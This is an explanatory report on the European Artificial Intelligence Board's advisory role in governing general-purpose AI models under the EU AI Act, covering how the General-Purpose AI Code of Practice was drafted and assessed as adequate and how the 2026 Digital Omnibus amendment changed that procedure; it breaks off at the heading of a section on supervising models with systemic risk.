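# The European Artificial Intelligence Board's role in governing general-purpose AI models and in the Code of Practice

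## The Board, the AI Office and the rules for general-purpose AI models

The European Artificial Intelligence Board (the Board) is an advisory body in which every Member State of the European Union (EU) has one seat. The EU set it up under the AI Act, the 2024 regulation that lays down EU-wide rules for artificial intelligence. National authorities enforce the rules for most AI systems, and the Board helps them apply the law consistently across countries. General-purpose AI models are the large models on which chatbots and many other products run. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the rules for these models itself through one of its departments, the AI Office, with advice from the Board.

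This arrangement rests on Article 88 of the Act. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the regulation that amended the Act in July 2026, restates in its preamble that the Commission has "exclusive competence" over general-purpose models. A national authority therefore cannot bring its own case against a company for breaching the obligations that apply to these models.

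The 2026 amendment also widened the AI Office's authority over finished AI systems. The Office is now the sole supervisor of systems built by the developer of the underlying general-purpose model, or by a company in the same corporate group, and of AI systems within very large online platforms and search engines. National authorities still supervise some areas, such as critical infrastructure and the administration of justice. As supervision shifts to the AI Office, the Board matters more to national governments because it is one of the few standing forums where they can comment on how the Office supervises these systems.

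### Which models the rules cover

The legal definition of a general-purpose AI model, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 51* reproduces, covers a model that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can form part of many different systems or applications. It applies regardless of how the developer releases the model, but excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

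Generality is hard to measure, so the Commission's guidelines add a numerical threshold. According to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, a model counts as general-purpose if it can generate language and its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations. A floating-point operation is a single arithmetic step, such as one multiplication, and the total roughly measures how much computing went into the model.

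Some general-purpose models also carry systemic risk. *Article 55* on artificialintelligenceact.eu defines this as a risk that is specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread at scale along the value chain, through the products that other companies build on the model. The market impact must come from the models' reach or from actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The European Commission's questions and answers describe systemic risks as "risks of large-scale harm from the most advanced" models, or from others with an equivalent impact.

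Under the European Commission's *Article 51* (consolidated text as of 27 July 2026), a model enters this category in either of two ways. It may have "high impact capabilities", which the law presumes once training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, a hundred times the figure in the guidelines. Or the Commission may decide that it has equivalent capabilities or impact, either on its own initiative or after a qualified alert, which is a formal warning from the Scientific Panel of independent experts.

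The 10^25 threshold dates from 2023, and the European Commission lists it as "currently under review". In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, the journalist Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April that tens of models were likely to pass the threshold within months. Experts and EU governments had urged an update, but the Commission had not committed to one.

Changing the number would take a delegated act, a measure by which the Commission amends details of a law without a full legislative procedure. The Board discusses draft delegated acts, so governments that want a different number can argue for it there. They cannot block a change in the Board, but they can do so through the Council of the EU, which, like the Parliament, has three months to object.

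### What providers must do

The Act's obligations fall on the provider, the company or other body that develops a model, or commissions its development, and places it on the EU market. The European Commission's *Article 53* contains the duties of all providers of general-purpose models:

- to write technical documentation and keep it current, so that the AI Office and national authorities can request it;
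- to give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations and to meet their own legal obligations;
- to adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including when rights holders have opted out of text and data mining;
- to publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the training content, on a template from the AI Office.

Models are exempt from the first two duties if they are released under a free and open-source licence and their weights, architecture and usage information are public. Models with systemic risk are not exempt.

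Providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk have additional obligations. Under *Article 55* of the AI Act, reproduced online by RGPD, they must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave. They must also assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model, and track and report serious incidents. Incident reports go to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities, but not to the Board. Providers must also notify the Commission that they have such a model.

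Providers can use the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code) to demonstrate compliance. Independent experts drafted it, and the Commission and the Board judged it adequate on 1 August 2025. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) summarises its three chapters. Under the Transparency chapter, signatories document each model on a standard form, keep the documentation for at least ten years and supply it to the AI Office and downstream companies on request. Under the Copyright chapter, they collect only lawfully accessible web content, respect machine-readable opt-outs such as robots.txt files, and give rights holders a contact point for complaints. Under the Safety and Security chapter, which concerns only models with systemic risk, they identify and analyse those risks, decide before release whether they are acceptable, and report the results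 to the AI Office.

A provider that does not sign the Code must show the Commission another adequate means of compliance. In the Digital Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council note that codes of practice have "limited legal effect" and do not give signatories a presumption of conformity. Article 53 grants that presumption only to providers that comply with harmonised European standards.

### Who sits on the Board and how it works

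Each government designates its representative for three years, renewable once. The European Commission's *Article 65* requires the representative to have the competences and powers at home to contribute actively to the Board's tasks, and to be able to promote coordination among the national authorities that apply the Act. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, attends as an observer. The EEA-EFTA countries (Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) also attend as observers, according to the Commission's page on the Board. The Board can invite other authorities and experts case by case.

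The AI Office attends Board meetings without a vote, but it is also the Board's secretariat, convening meetings at the chair's request and preparing the agenda. The Office, which supervises general-purpose models, therefore organises the meetings of the body that advises on that supervision. Article 65 provides some protection against undue influence. It requires the agenda to follow the Board's tasks and rules of procedure, and the Board to operate in a way that safeguards its objectivity and impartiality. Even so, the AI Office probably has more influence over what the Board discusses than its lack of a vote suggests.

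Under Article 65, the representatives adopt the Board's rules of procedure by a two-thirds majority, and those rules govern all other voting. The Board must have two standing sub-groups, one for the market surveillance authorities that police products already on sale and one for the authorities that oversee notified bodies, the organisations that certify products. It may also create others, and the GPAI Steering Group, which covers general-purpose models, is one of these optional sub-groups.

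The full Board held ten meetings between 10 September 2024 and 18 November 2026, about one every three months. That pace is better suited to general advice than to a fast-moving case about a single model, which is one reason the sub-groups matter.

A representative of one of the Member States chairs the Board. Poland held the chair in March 2025 and Ireland in November 2026, each while it held the rotating six-month presidency of the Council of the EU. According to the European Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026), the Board endorsed new rules of procedure on 18 November, under which it will instead elect its chair for two years. The next meeting, which the Commission expects in early March 2027, will be the first under these rules. The Board's powers stay the same, but a two-year chair will have time to follow a file from beginning to end, which is difficult in six months.

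### The Board's tasks on general-purpose models

Those powers are in Article 66. The Board's general mission, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 66*, is to "advise and assist" the Commission and the Member States. A list of things that the Board "may in particular" do follows, and four of them bear on general-purpose models:

- "provide advice" on implementing the Act, in particular on enforcing the rules for general-purpose models (point c);
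- "issue recommendations and written opinions", including on how codes of practice are developed and applied (point e);
- "provide opinions" to the Commission on qualified alerts about general-purpose models (point n);
- "receive opinions" from Member States on those alerts, and on their experience of supervising AI systems that contain such models (point o).

All four are forms of advice or exchange. The Board cannot open an investigation, demand documents from a provider or impose a fine, and Article 66 does not oblige the Commission to follow its recommendations. Point (e) gives the Board some independence by letting it issue opinions on its own initiative. The Digital Omnibus left Article 66 unchanged, but elsewhere it requires the Commission to take "utmost account" of the Board's opinion when assessing codes of practice.

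General-purpose models are only part of the Board's work. The European Commission lists six documents that the Board has endorsed, and just one, the adequacy assessment of the Code, is mainly about these models. The others concern medical devices, technical standards and a separate code on labelling AI-generated content. The list somewhat understates the Board's involvement, because representatives can give advice in meetings without producing a document.

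The November 2026 meeting had a similarly broad agenda. According to the European Commission, participants reviewed AI capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research, all of which are relevant to the most advanced models. They also discussed industrial policy, road tests of autonomous vehicles and national work on AI literacy.

### The Scientific Panel and the Advisory Forum

Two other bodies give advice under the Act, and their members do not represent governments. The Scientific Panel consists of 60 independent experts who, according to the European Commission, alert the AI Office to systemic risks and advise on how to classify and evaluate general-purpose models. Under the European Commission's *Article 67*, the Advisory Forum advises the Board and the Commission. Its members come from industry, start-ups, small businesses, civil society and academia.

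The Commission appointed the members of both bodies only in June 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026), so neither body was in place while experts drafted the Code or when the Board assessed it.

The Board can ask the Forum for an opinion or a recommendation. The EU's Fundamental Rights Agency, its cybersecurity agency ENISA, and the standards bodies CEN, CENELEC and ETSI have permanent seats on the Forum. At the Forum's second meeting, on 16 November 2026, members elected two co-chairs, one for commercial and one for non-commercial interests. They also discussed AI companions and AI agents, on which the AI Office wants advice, according to the European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting*. Member States can also call on the Scientific Panel's experts individually, though they may have to pay fees.

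### When the rules apply

Four dates govern the rules for general-purpose models.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 10 July 2025 | The Commission publishes the Code |
| 2 August 2025 | Providers' duties begin to apply |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's enforcement powers begin |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for models already on the market before 2 August 2025 |

For the first year, providers of new models had legal duties that the Commission could not yet enforce. Since August 2026, it has been able to demand information, obtain access to models and order recalls. The Digital Omnibus postponed the main obligations for high-risk AI systems, such as those that employers use in recruitment, to December 2027 and August 2028, but did not change the dates for general-purpose models.

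Articles 65 and 66 began to apply only on 2 August 2025, after the Board had met four times and the Code was finished.

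## How the Board was consulted while the Code was drafted

Article 56 of the AI Act, which governs codes of practice, began to apply on 2 August 2025, three months after its own deadline of 2 May 2025 for the first codes. The Board therefore had no binding duty under Article 56 while experts were drafting the Code. The AI Office still organised the work along the lines of the article, and the article is the best guide to the role lawmakers intended for the Board.

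### The Board's part under Article 56

Paragraphs 2 and 4 concern the Board during drafting, and both give it a task jointly with the AI Office. Under paragraph 2, the two bodies "shall aim to ensure" that a code covers at least the duties in Articles 53 and 55. The paragraph lists four subjects:

- how providers keep their documentation up to date;
- how detailed the public summary of training content should be;
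- which types of systemic risk exist at EU level, and where they come from;
- how providers should assess and manage those risks.

Under paragraph 4, the Office and the Board aim to ensure that a code states its objectives clearly and contains commitments or measures, with performance indicators "as appropriate". They also look after the interests of everyone concerned, including people affected by AI.

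The phrase "aim to ensure" in Article 56 creates a duty to try. The article does not give the Board early access to drafts, a minimum period for comments or a vote on the text.

The AI Office alone handles the organising tasks. It encourages and facilitates the drafting (paragraph 1), may invite providers and national authorities to take part (paragraph 3), and aims to ensure that participants report regularly on how they carry out their commitments (paragraph 5). The Office therefore decides how and when a code is written, although governments share responsibility for its content.

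Article 56 lists the summary of training content as a subject for codes, but the AI Office wrote the mandatory template for the summary and kept it separate from the voluntary Code. According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Office planned to discuss the template with the Board's sub-group and the European Parliament before the Commission adopted it.

### From the call for participants to the second draft

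The AI Office opened its call for participants on 30 July 2024, two days before the Act entered into force. The Board had not yet held an official meeting, but its future members had met once, on 19 June, for a preparatory session. According to IEU Monitoring (2024), the agenda included choosing a chair and creating sub-groups.

The Board then held its first official meeting on 10 September. The European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Board kicks off work on uptake of AI* (2024) describes a session mainly about the Board's organisation, its rules of procedure and general AI policy, with a progress update on the Commission's first tasks under the Act. Eight days later, the public consultation on the Code closed with 427 submissions.

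Nearly 1,000 participants, including companies, civil society groups, rights holders and academics, attended the online opening session on 30 September. They divided into four working groups, one on transparency and copyright and three on systemic risk. The AI Office selected thirteen independent experts as chairs and vice-chairs to write the text, and they produced drafts on 14 November 2024, 19 December 2024 and 11 March 2025. In each round, participants could comment in meetings and in writing, and model providers also had separate workshops with the chairs.

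Governments were consulted separately through the GPAI Steering Group, which brings together national experts from the 27 Member States. The group first met on 27 November 2024, according to the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024), and the chairs presented the first draft there, which had been public for almost two weeks.

The chairs reported their progress to the full Board on 10 December. The European Commission's *Second meeting of the AI Board* (2024) lists the report as one item in a full day that also covered AI literacy, national supervision and cooperation with Singapore. The Board adopted its sub-groups' terms of reference at the same meeting, so the Steering Group had apparently started work on the Code before the Board formally settled the group's remit.

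In its timeline, the Commission describes the Board as "debriefed" on 10 December. That seems accurate, because the Commission's summary of the meeting mentions a presentation but no opinion or request from the members. The second draft appeared nine days later, which left the chairs little time to act on anything governments had said, and they also had 354 written submissions on the first draft to consider.

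The European Parliament, which Article 56 does not mention, was more outspoken. Its working group on the AI Act met the chairs on 11 December. The next day the group's co-chair, the Italian MEP Brando Benifei, told a parliamentary committee that certain measures needed to be clearer and stronger, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs make their first reports on code of good practice*.

The AI Office planned another meeting between the chairs and the Steering Group for late January 2025. It expected the third draft in the week of 17 February, but the chairs needed three more weeks.

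### The minutes of March 2025

The Board's third meeting took place on 24 March 2025, thirteen days after the third draft of the Code came out. The minutes, the European Commission's *AI Board meeting* (2025), list every Member State except Romania as present. The Code shared an agenda item with six other pieces of work, including guidelines on prohibited AI practices, the template for the training summary and the call for the Scientific Panel.

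The minutes are brief on the Code itself. Members welcomed "the progress and recent changes" in the third draft. Several stressed the need for more consultation of Member States and longer consultation periods. Members also wanted easily understood material to accompany the technical guidelines.

The request for more consultation follows the list of all seven pieces of work, so it may have been about the Commission's guidelines as much as the Code. Still, nearly eight months after the call for participants, several governments evidently felt that the Commission was not giving them enough say or time.

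The members decided by consensus that day to communicate jointly about the Act, adopt terms of reference for further sub-groups and create a new sub-group to review the Board's rules of procedure. The minutes contain no vote, recommendation or written opinion on the Code.

The AI Office scheduled an online technical briefing for 3 April, at which the Board and the GPAI Steering Group would discuss the third draft. In the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the chairs had asked working-group participants and observers for written comments by 30 March, four days before the briefing. Governments may have had longer to comment, since they also had their own channel through the Board.

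The minutes do not link any comment on the Code to a country. Near the end of the meeting, one member made suggestions about how detailed the minutes should be. The members then agreed that anyone who wanted their position on record would have to say so when speaking.

This rule makes the minutes much less useful to outsiders. "Several" could mean four governments or fifteen. The minutes do not show whether the governments that wanted longer consultation objected to the Code's content, or whether they included the countries with the largest AI companies. Anonymity may make the discussion franker, but it also prevents national parliaments from checking what their governments argued.

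### The final months

The deadline of 2 May passed without a finished Code, and the chairs did not publish a fourth draft. *EU AI Act's Code of Practice and summary of training content*, by STM, a trade association of academic publishers, reported that the AI Office had the text and was going to consult the Board during June. Meanwhile, according to STM, the Office was talking to individual model providers to win their support, without disclosing key elements such as the copyright measures. STM represents rights holders and was campaigning for more transparency, so it was not neutral, but its account suggests that the last round was less open than the earlier ones.

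The Board met again on 30 June. The European Commission's page about the Board gives only the date of the meeting and refers readers to the Commission's register of expert groups for the minutes. Three days after the meeting, a spokesperson said in Reuters' *Code of practice to help firms comply with AI rules may apply* (2025) that the Board was discussing when to implement the Code, "with the end of 2025 being considered".

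That remark concerned timing rather than content. Several governments, along with companies such as Google, Meta, Mistral and ASML, had called for a delay to the AI Act, partly because the Code was not ready. Some members' governments had therefore already taken a position on the question the Board was discussing, though the Board's minutes would not necessarily name them.

On 2 July, the AI Office held a workshop with companies about the latest draft and the benefits of signing. *Commission mulls offering companies signing AI Code compliance grace period* (Kroet, 2025) reported that day that the Commission was considering giving signatories extra time to comply and tentatively planned to publish the Code on 10 July. The text was probably close to final when the Board met on 30 June, ten days before the planned publication.

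The Commission published the Code on 10 July. Its announcement, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*, described endorsement by the Member States as a step still to come. The Member States had their formal say only after publication, in the assessment of 1 August.

### Peukert's explanation

Alexander Peukert, a law professor who co-chaired the work on the copyright rules, considers the Board's role in the drafting largely advisory, or even that of an observer. The law partly accounts for this limited role, but Peukert mainly blames timing. The Board and its Steering Group were set up only at the end of 2024, after the process had begun, and the Member States could not keep up with the AI Office.

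Peukert's date for the Board, "the end of 2024", does not match the Commission's. Stieffatre, in *AI Board holds first orientation meeting*, also reported that the Board held its first official meeting on 10 September 2024, before the opening session of the drafting process. Peukert's date does fit the Steering Group, which first met on 27 November, and the sub-groups' terms of reference, which the Board adopted in December. Peukert's argument holds once the date is corrected, because governments had no specialised group to examine a draft until after the first one was published.

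Peukert puts the influence of national supervisory authorities on the Code at zero, probably because none was operational in time. A letter from the European Commission's AI Office, *Member States’ nominations for ‘Phase III’ AI Board sub-groups* (2025), supports this explanation. On 28 July 2025, after the Code was finished, the Office was still asking governments to nominate members for the sub-groups of national authorities. It advised countries that had not yet designated an authority to nominate people provisionally.

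This judgement carries weight because Peukert saw the process from the inside, but it has limits. All the chairs signed a confidentiality declaration that bars them from revealing details before July 2030 without the AI Office's permission. In addition, Peukert worked on copyright, and governments may have had more influence on the safety and security chapter.

The Commission's description is more generous than Peukert's, referring to the "close involvement" of Member States throughout, via the Board. The two accounts are compatible because the Commission is describing contact rather than influence, which is Peukert's subject. The chairs met national representatives repeatedly and list the meetings in their introduction to the third draft, but they do not connect any particular change in the text to those meetings.

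Late arrival is also unlikely to be the whole explanation, because several Board members still wanted more consultation in March 2025, when the Steering Group had existed for almost four months. The drafting method mattered too. Committees that write European standards work by consensus, whereas the chairs of the Code could adopt rules that many participants opposed. National representatives could try to persuade the chairs but had no power to block a rule.

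The idea of a code seems to have come from national governments. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy circulated an informal paper on foundation models, then the usual term for general-purpose models. They opposed "un-tested norms" for these models and proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", with European standards to follow later. Neither the Parliament nor the Council had suggested codes of practice in its official position. The EU institutions added them to the Act during closed negotiations, and Peukert infers that the idea came from the informal paper.

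The three governments had proposed that companies regulate themselves, but under the AI Office's procedure independent experts wrote the rules and companies decided whether to sign.

### A comparison with the second code

A second code, the Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content, offers a test of the explanation from timing. It covers marking AI output and labelling deepfakes and some AI-generated text. The AI Office again ran a process with many participants and working groups led by chairs, but this time the Board had a year of experience when the work began.

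The Board also organised itself sooner. In *Member States’ nominations AI Board sub-group on transparency*, Sioli (2025) told governments on behalf of the AI Office that the Board had decided to set up a sub-group "at the occasion of the launch" of the process. Each country was to nominate a technical expert and a substitute from its ministries by 15 October 2025, before the first meeting on 23 October.

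| Step | General-purpose AI Code | Code on AI-generated content |
|---|---|---|
| Call for participants | 30 July 2024 | 4 September 2025 |
| First meeting of the Board's sub-group | 27 November 2024 | 23 October 2025 (scheduled) |
| Final text published | 10 July 2025 | 10 June 2026 |
| Board's adequacy assessment | 1 August 2025 | 9 July 2026 |

The gap between the call and the sub-group's first meeting shrank from seventeen weeks to seven. Governments' input also became more visible. On 20 March 2026, the chairs presented their second draft to the full Board and answered questions. According to the European Commission's *Seventh AI Board meeting* (2026), that draft included contributions Member States had submitted through the Board.

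The final steps changed less. The Board reviewed the final version at its meeting on 11 June, according to Digital Watch's *EU AI Board reviews AI Act implementation and tech sovereignty agenda*. The European Commission had announced the code's publication the day before in *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026). Reed Smith's *Transparency obligations for AI-generated content* and Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission and AI Board adopted Code of Practice* both report that the Commission judged the code adequate on 8 July and the Board did so a day later.

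The comparison supports part of Peukert's explanation. With a sub-group in place near the start, governments could send written contributions, and the drafters used at least some of them. The comparison also suggests that speed alone was not the obstacle, since governments took part more visibly in the second code even though it took about nine months from call to final text, two months less than the first. Being ready at the start probably mattered more than having a long time to comment.

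Two cases are too few to settle the matter, however, and they differ in more than timing. The second code is narrower, and its subject is closer to governments' own work because the labelling duties apply to AI systems, most of which national authorities supervise. The AI Office may also have become more willing to listen after the complaints of March 2025. The Commission has not identified which passages of the second code came from Member States, so their contributions could have changed important rules or only a few words.

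## How the Board and the Commission judged the Code adequate

On 1 August 2025, three weeks after the Code's publication, the Commission and the Board each judged the Code adequate in its own document. The Member States gave their formal opinion on the Code through the Board's assessment. Both assessments followed Article 56(6) of the AI Act, which the EU rewrote a year later.

### The original procedure

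At the time, the first part of Article 56(6) required the AI Office and the Board to jointly assess whether a code covered the obligations in Articles 53 and 55, publish their assessment of its adequacy, and regularly monitor whether participants were achieving the code's objectives. The text on ai-act-law.eu preserves this wording.

The second part allowed the Commission to adopt an implementing act to "approve a code of practice and give it a general validity within the Union". A committee of national representatives votes on drafts of such acts, and a qualified majority against a draft stops the Commission from adopting it, unless the Commission wins on appeal. Governments therefore had more power in that committee than on the Board.

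The Act did not define general validity. Peukert takes it to mean that a code would become the only set of rules by which providers could demonstrate compliance, whether or not they had signed it. Peukert argues that the consequences would be so far-reaching that the Commission should have given a code this status only after it had proved effective in practice and no adequate alternative had emerged.

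Under Article 56(9), the Commission could write "common rules" itself, again by an implementing act, if no code was ready by 2 August 2025 or if the AI Office found the code inadequate. Companies that disliked the draft Code therefore had a reason to keep negotiating, since the Commission's rules would have been binding and might have been more burdensome.

### If the Board alone had objected

The fallback depends on the AI Office's view and does not mention the Board's, so a negative assessment from the Board alone would not have allowed the Commission to impose common rules.

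The Board's refusal to approve the Code would still have caused serious difficulty. In its guidelines of July 2025, the Commission wrote that providers could demonstrate compliance through a code that both the AI Office and the Board had assessed as adequate. Its *General FAQ* on signing sets the same condition. If only the Office had approved the Code, it would not have met the Commission's own condition. The Commission could have tried to approve the Code by an implementing act, but the governments represented on the Board would also have voted on that act in the committee.

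The Act had no procedure for settling such a disagreement. The AI Office would probably have asked the chairs for changes, and providers would have started the first year of their obligations without a recognised code. That prospect gave the Board some leverage, but governments had little reason to use it, because a refusal would also have hurt European developers such as Mistral and Aleph Alpha.

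The 2026 amendment removed most of that leverage. According to the consolidated text in Holistic AI's *Article 56 Codes of Practice*, the Commission now makes the assessment, "taking utmost account of the opinion of the Board", and publishes it alone. The Commission could probably overrule a negative opinion if it explained why. In exchange, the Board must now give its opinion before the Commission decides, which the original wording did not require.

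### The two documents of 1 August 2025

The Commission assessed the Code in Opinion C(2025) 5361, and the Board did so in a separate adequacy assessment. The Act referred to a single assessment by the two bodies, but the Opinion noted that the Board would issue its own, according to Digital Policy Alert.

The Act gave the AI Office the job of assessing the Code, but the Commission issued the Opinion. This difference matters little legally because the Office is part of the Commission and, under Article 3 of the Act, references to the Office count as references to the Commission.

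The European Commission's one-sentence summary of the Board's conclusion describes the Code as "an adequate voluntary tool" for demonstrating compliance. The summary does not mention a vote, reservations or requests for changes. Peukert writes that there was no formal voting in the process.

The Board's members had 22 days from the Code's publication to agree on their assessment. The full Board met on 30 June and not again until 24 October, so they must have agreed between meetings, probably in writing. The GPAI Steering Group may have discussed the final text during those 22 days. In 2026, the Board also issued its assessment of the code on AI-generated content between meetings, four weeks after one and ten weeks before the next.

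Both documents also came one day before Article 56 began to apply. This was early in strictly legal terms, but it let providers rely on the Code from the first day of their obligations.

### The Commission's reasons

CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as tool for compliance* summarises the Opinion, in which the Commission found that the Code "adequately covers" the obligations in Articles 53 and 55, sets clear objectives and gives providers practical tools. The Code's twelve commitments are unevenly divided among its chapters because the duties for models with systemic risk are much more complex than the others.

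| Duty in the Act | Where providers find the details | Commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation and information for downstream companies | Transparency chapter | 1 |
| Copyright policy | Copyright chapter | 1 |
| Public summary of training content | The AI Office's mandatory template, outside the Code | None |
| Evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reporting and cybersecurity for models with systemic risk | Safety and Security chapter | 10 |

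On transparency, the Commission cited the standard Model Documentation Form. On safety and security, it cited the procedures for evaluating models, protecting them from attack and managing risk inside the company, and the detailed appendices on types of risk and ways to mitigate them. On copyright, it warned that following the Code does not replace a company's wider duties under EU law.

Article 56 lists the public summary of training content as a subject for codes, so on a strict reading the Code leaves out something it should contain. The omission matters little in practice, because every provider must use the AI Office's template for the summary, including those that have not signed the Code.

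The Code's lack of key performance indicators is a more substantial gap. Key performance indicators are measurable targets, such as the share of serious incidents that a company reports on time. The second draft included them, but the final text does not. According to CADE, the Commission accepted this because it considered the Code's reporting commitments, especially those on systemic risk, adequate for the current stage.

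Article 56(4) allowed the Commission to do so, since it calls for indicators only "as appropriate". It may also have been too early in 2025 to agree on measures for the most advanced models, when methods for testing these models were changing quickly. But company reports are a weaker basis for monitoring than indicators, because each company can describe its work in its own way. This makes it harder to compare signatories or tell whether the Code is achieving its objectives.

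### What makes a code "approved"

Under the original Act, providers that did not adhere to an "approved code of practice" had to demonstrate another adequate means of compliance. The Act did not make clear what counted as approval.

Article 56(6) used the verb "approve" only for implementing acts, which suggested that the Code needed one. The Commission appeared to agree in an FAQ about the Code, writing that approval by an implementing act would give the Code general validity, so that adherence "becomes a means to demonstrate compliance with the AI Act". On this reading, the assessments of 1 August 2025 were not enough, and companies had signed a Code that did not yet have the legal effect they expected.

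Peukert argues that the adequacy assessment was sufficient, relying mainly on two older EU laws that seem to have influenced Article 56. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, a supervisory authority approves a code of conduct, and the Commission can later give the approved code general validity. The two steps have different effects. Codes under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, also take effect without an implementing act. Peukert concludes that the AI Act should work the same way, with a modest legal effect after an assessment and a much stronger one after a formal Commission act.

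The Commission's later statements support Peukert's view. Its July 2025 guidelines and its FAQ on signing both refer to the assessment by the AI Office and the Board as the condition for relying on the Code, and neither requires providers to wait for an implementing act. The Commission does not appear to have adopted one for the Code.

The EU largely settled the dispute in July 2026, when the European Parliament and Council used the Digital Omnibus to remove the Commission's power to approve codes by an implementing act, and with it the concept of general validity. They explained in the preamble that formal approval was "not strictly necessary" because codes have limited legal effect, and that providers should be able to rely on codes "assessed as adequate". The preamble guides interpretation and is not binding, but the competing procedure no longer exists. The Code's status should also be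 safe under the new wording, since the Commission issued its own Opinion in 2025 and the Board agreed with it.

The uncertainty probably did little harm. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the Commission could begin enforcing the rules, so no company had to defend its reliance on the Code while the question was open.

However, the change took away the committee vote that national governments would have had if the Commission had wanted to make the Code generally valid. They would still have a vote if the Commission used the fallback in Article 56(9) to impose common rules, but their collective role in the Code itself is now limited to giving advice through the Board.

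### The effect of signing

A signatory can use the Code as evidence that it complies with the Act, but the Commission can still examine each case and decide that the signatory has broken the law. The Code does not give signatories the presumption of conformity that providers gain by following harmonised standards, which would require the Commission to start from the position that they comply.

Signing the Code mainly changes how the European Commission supervises a company. The Commission focuses on whether signatories keep to the Code, which should make supervision more predictable and reduce paperwork. It may also take a company's commitments into account when setting a fine. A provider that has not signed must explain its own methods to the AI Office and can expect more requests for information.

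The Commission also offered signatories a more lenient first year, which ended on 2 August 2026. It said that if a signatory had not fully implemented its commitments immediately after signing, the AI Office would treat it as acting in good faith and work with it towards full compliance.

Kroet (2025) reported on 1 August that 26 companies were among the first to sign the Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI, as well as Mistral and Aleph Alpha from Europe. The list covered most of the leading Western developers and many much smaller companies. The Commission set no deadline, so providers can still join.

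Meta refused to sign the Code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, argued in July 2025 that it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

The developer xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it must demonstrate compliance with the transparency and copyright rules by other means. Article 56(7) lets providers of models without systemic risk limit themselves to the duties in Article 53, which would mean signing the other two chapters, but it does not provide for xAI's combination. The European Commission nevertheless accepts partial signatures, and a company that opts out of a chapter loses the Code's benefits for that chapter.

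Peukert concludes that there are in effect three codes, whereas the adequacy assessment concerned whether the Code as a whole covered the Act's obligations. A company can now sign only the parts it finds acceptable, although this does not reduce its obligations under Article 53 or Article 55.

### A rubber stamp and a source of legitimacy

Peukert writes that the Commission and the Board "rubber-stamped" a text that already reflected the positions of all the key participants. Yet Peukert also considers the two bodies' positive assessments the strongest source of the Code's legitimacy.

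There is good evidence that the assessments were a formality. Peukert points out that signing and assessment could not otherwise have been completed in three weeks. The full Board did not meet during that time. The European Commission also asked existing providers to sign before 1 August, when the assessments had not yet been published. This suggests that it did not seriously expect a negative result.

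The assessment was quick but not necessarily careless, because national experts had already seen three public drafts and met the chairs by 10 July. However, the text was still changing late in the process. Andrews, in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, reported that members of the European Parliament had complained about not being consulted on last-minute changes. If governments first saw some of those changes in the final version, they had only three weeks to examine them.

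According to Peukert, national governments played a minor role in the drafting, so it is also doubtful that the text reflected their positions as fully as those of the AI Office and the model providers. The Board may therefore have agreed quickly because governments had few strong objections, or because they saw no realistic chance of changing the text.

The claim about legitimacy depends much more on who approved the Code than on how closely they examined it. The thirteen chairs and vice-chairs were unelected, unpaid experts, and most worked at institutions outside the EU. The companies that signed the Code had an obvious interest in its content. The European Commission counts more than 1,600 written submissions and 40 workshops, but participants could not vote on the result. Of those who had to accept the Code, only the Commission and the Board could do so on behalf of public institutions,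 and only the Board directly represented national governments.

Both judgements can therefore be correct. The Board's approval gave political backing to rules that experts had written, and it made governments partly responsible for them. But the approval is weak evidence that the rules are good. A short public statement from each government, or a recorded vote, would have made it much more meaningful.

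### Monitoring and review

According to CADE, the Commission can reassess the Code's adequacy. Under Article 56(6), the Commission and the Board must also regularly monitor whether participants are achieving the Code's objectives and whether the Code helps the Act work properly. The 2026 amendment kept this duty joint but made the Commission solely responsible for assessing adequacy. The article does not set a timetable or require the two bodies to publish their findings.

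Article 56(8) gives the task of updating the Code to the AI Office, with no role for the Board. The European Commission expects the Office to review the Code at least every two years, so the first review is due by the summer of 2027. New technology, new risks or experience with enforcement could lead to an earlier one. If the Commission reassesses a revised Code for adequacy, it will have to take utmost account of the Board's opinion, so the review may give governments their next formal chance to influence the Code's content.

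The Board has shown little public sign of having begun either task. The European Commission's list of documents the Board has endorsed includes the 2025 assessment but no later report on the Code, though representatives may have discussed the Code in meetings.

The Commission does most of the visible work on applying the Code. According to the Commission, signatories have set up a Signatory Taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to apply the Code consistently. In October 2026, the Commission also published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a detailed legal study of Commitment 8, which concerns who inside a company is responsible for systemic risk. One measure requires companies to assign responsibility for overseeing risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring their management, and providing assurance that this management works. The study gives this measure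 the most attention because it needs the most clarification, and offers companies a checklist.

The study illustrates why monitoring matters even after a positive assessment, since a code can cover a legal duty and still leave companies unsure what to do. The Board cannot easily find such problems on its own, because signatories send their safety reports to the AI Office and the Code has no indicators that outsiders could track. To do its share of the monitoring, the Board will need the Office to pass on at least a summary of what it learns from those reports.

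## What the Board does when models with systemic risk are supervised

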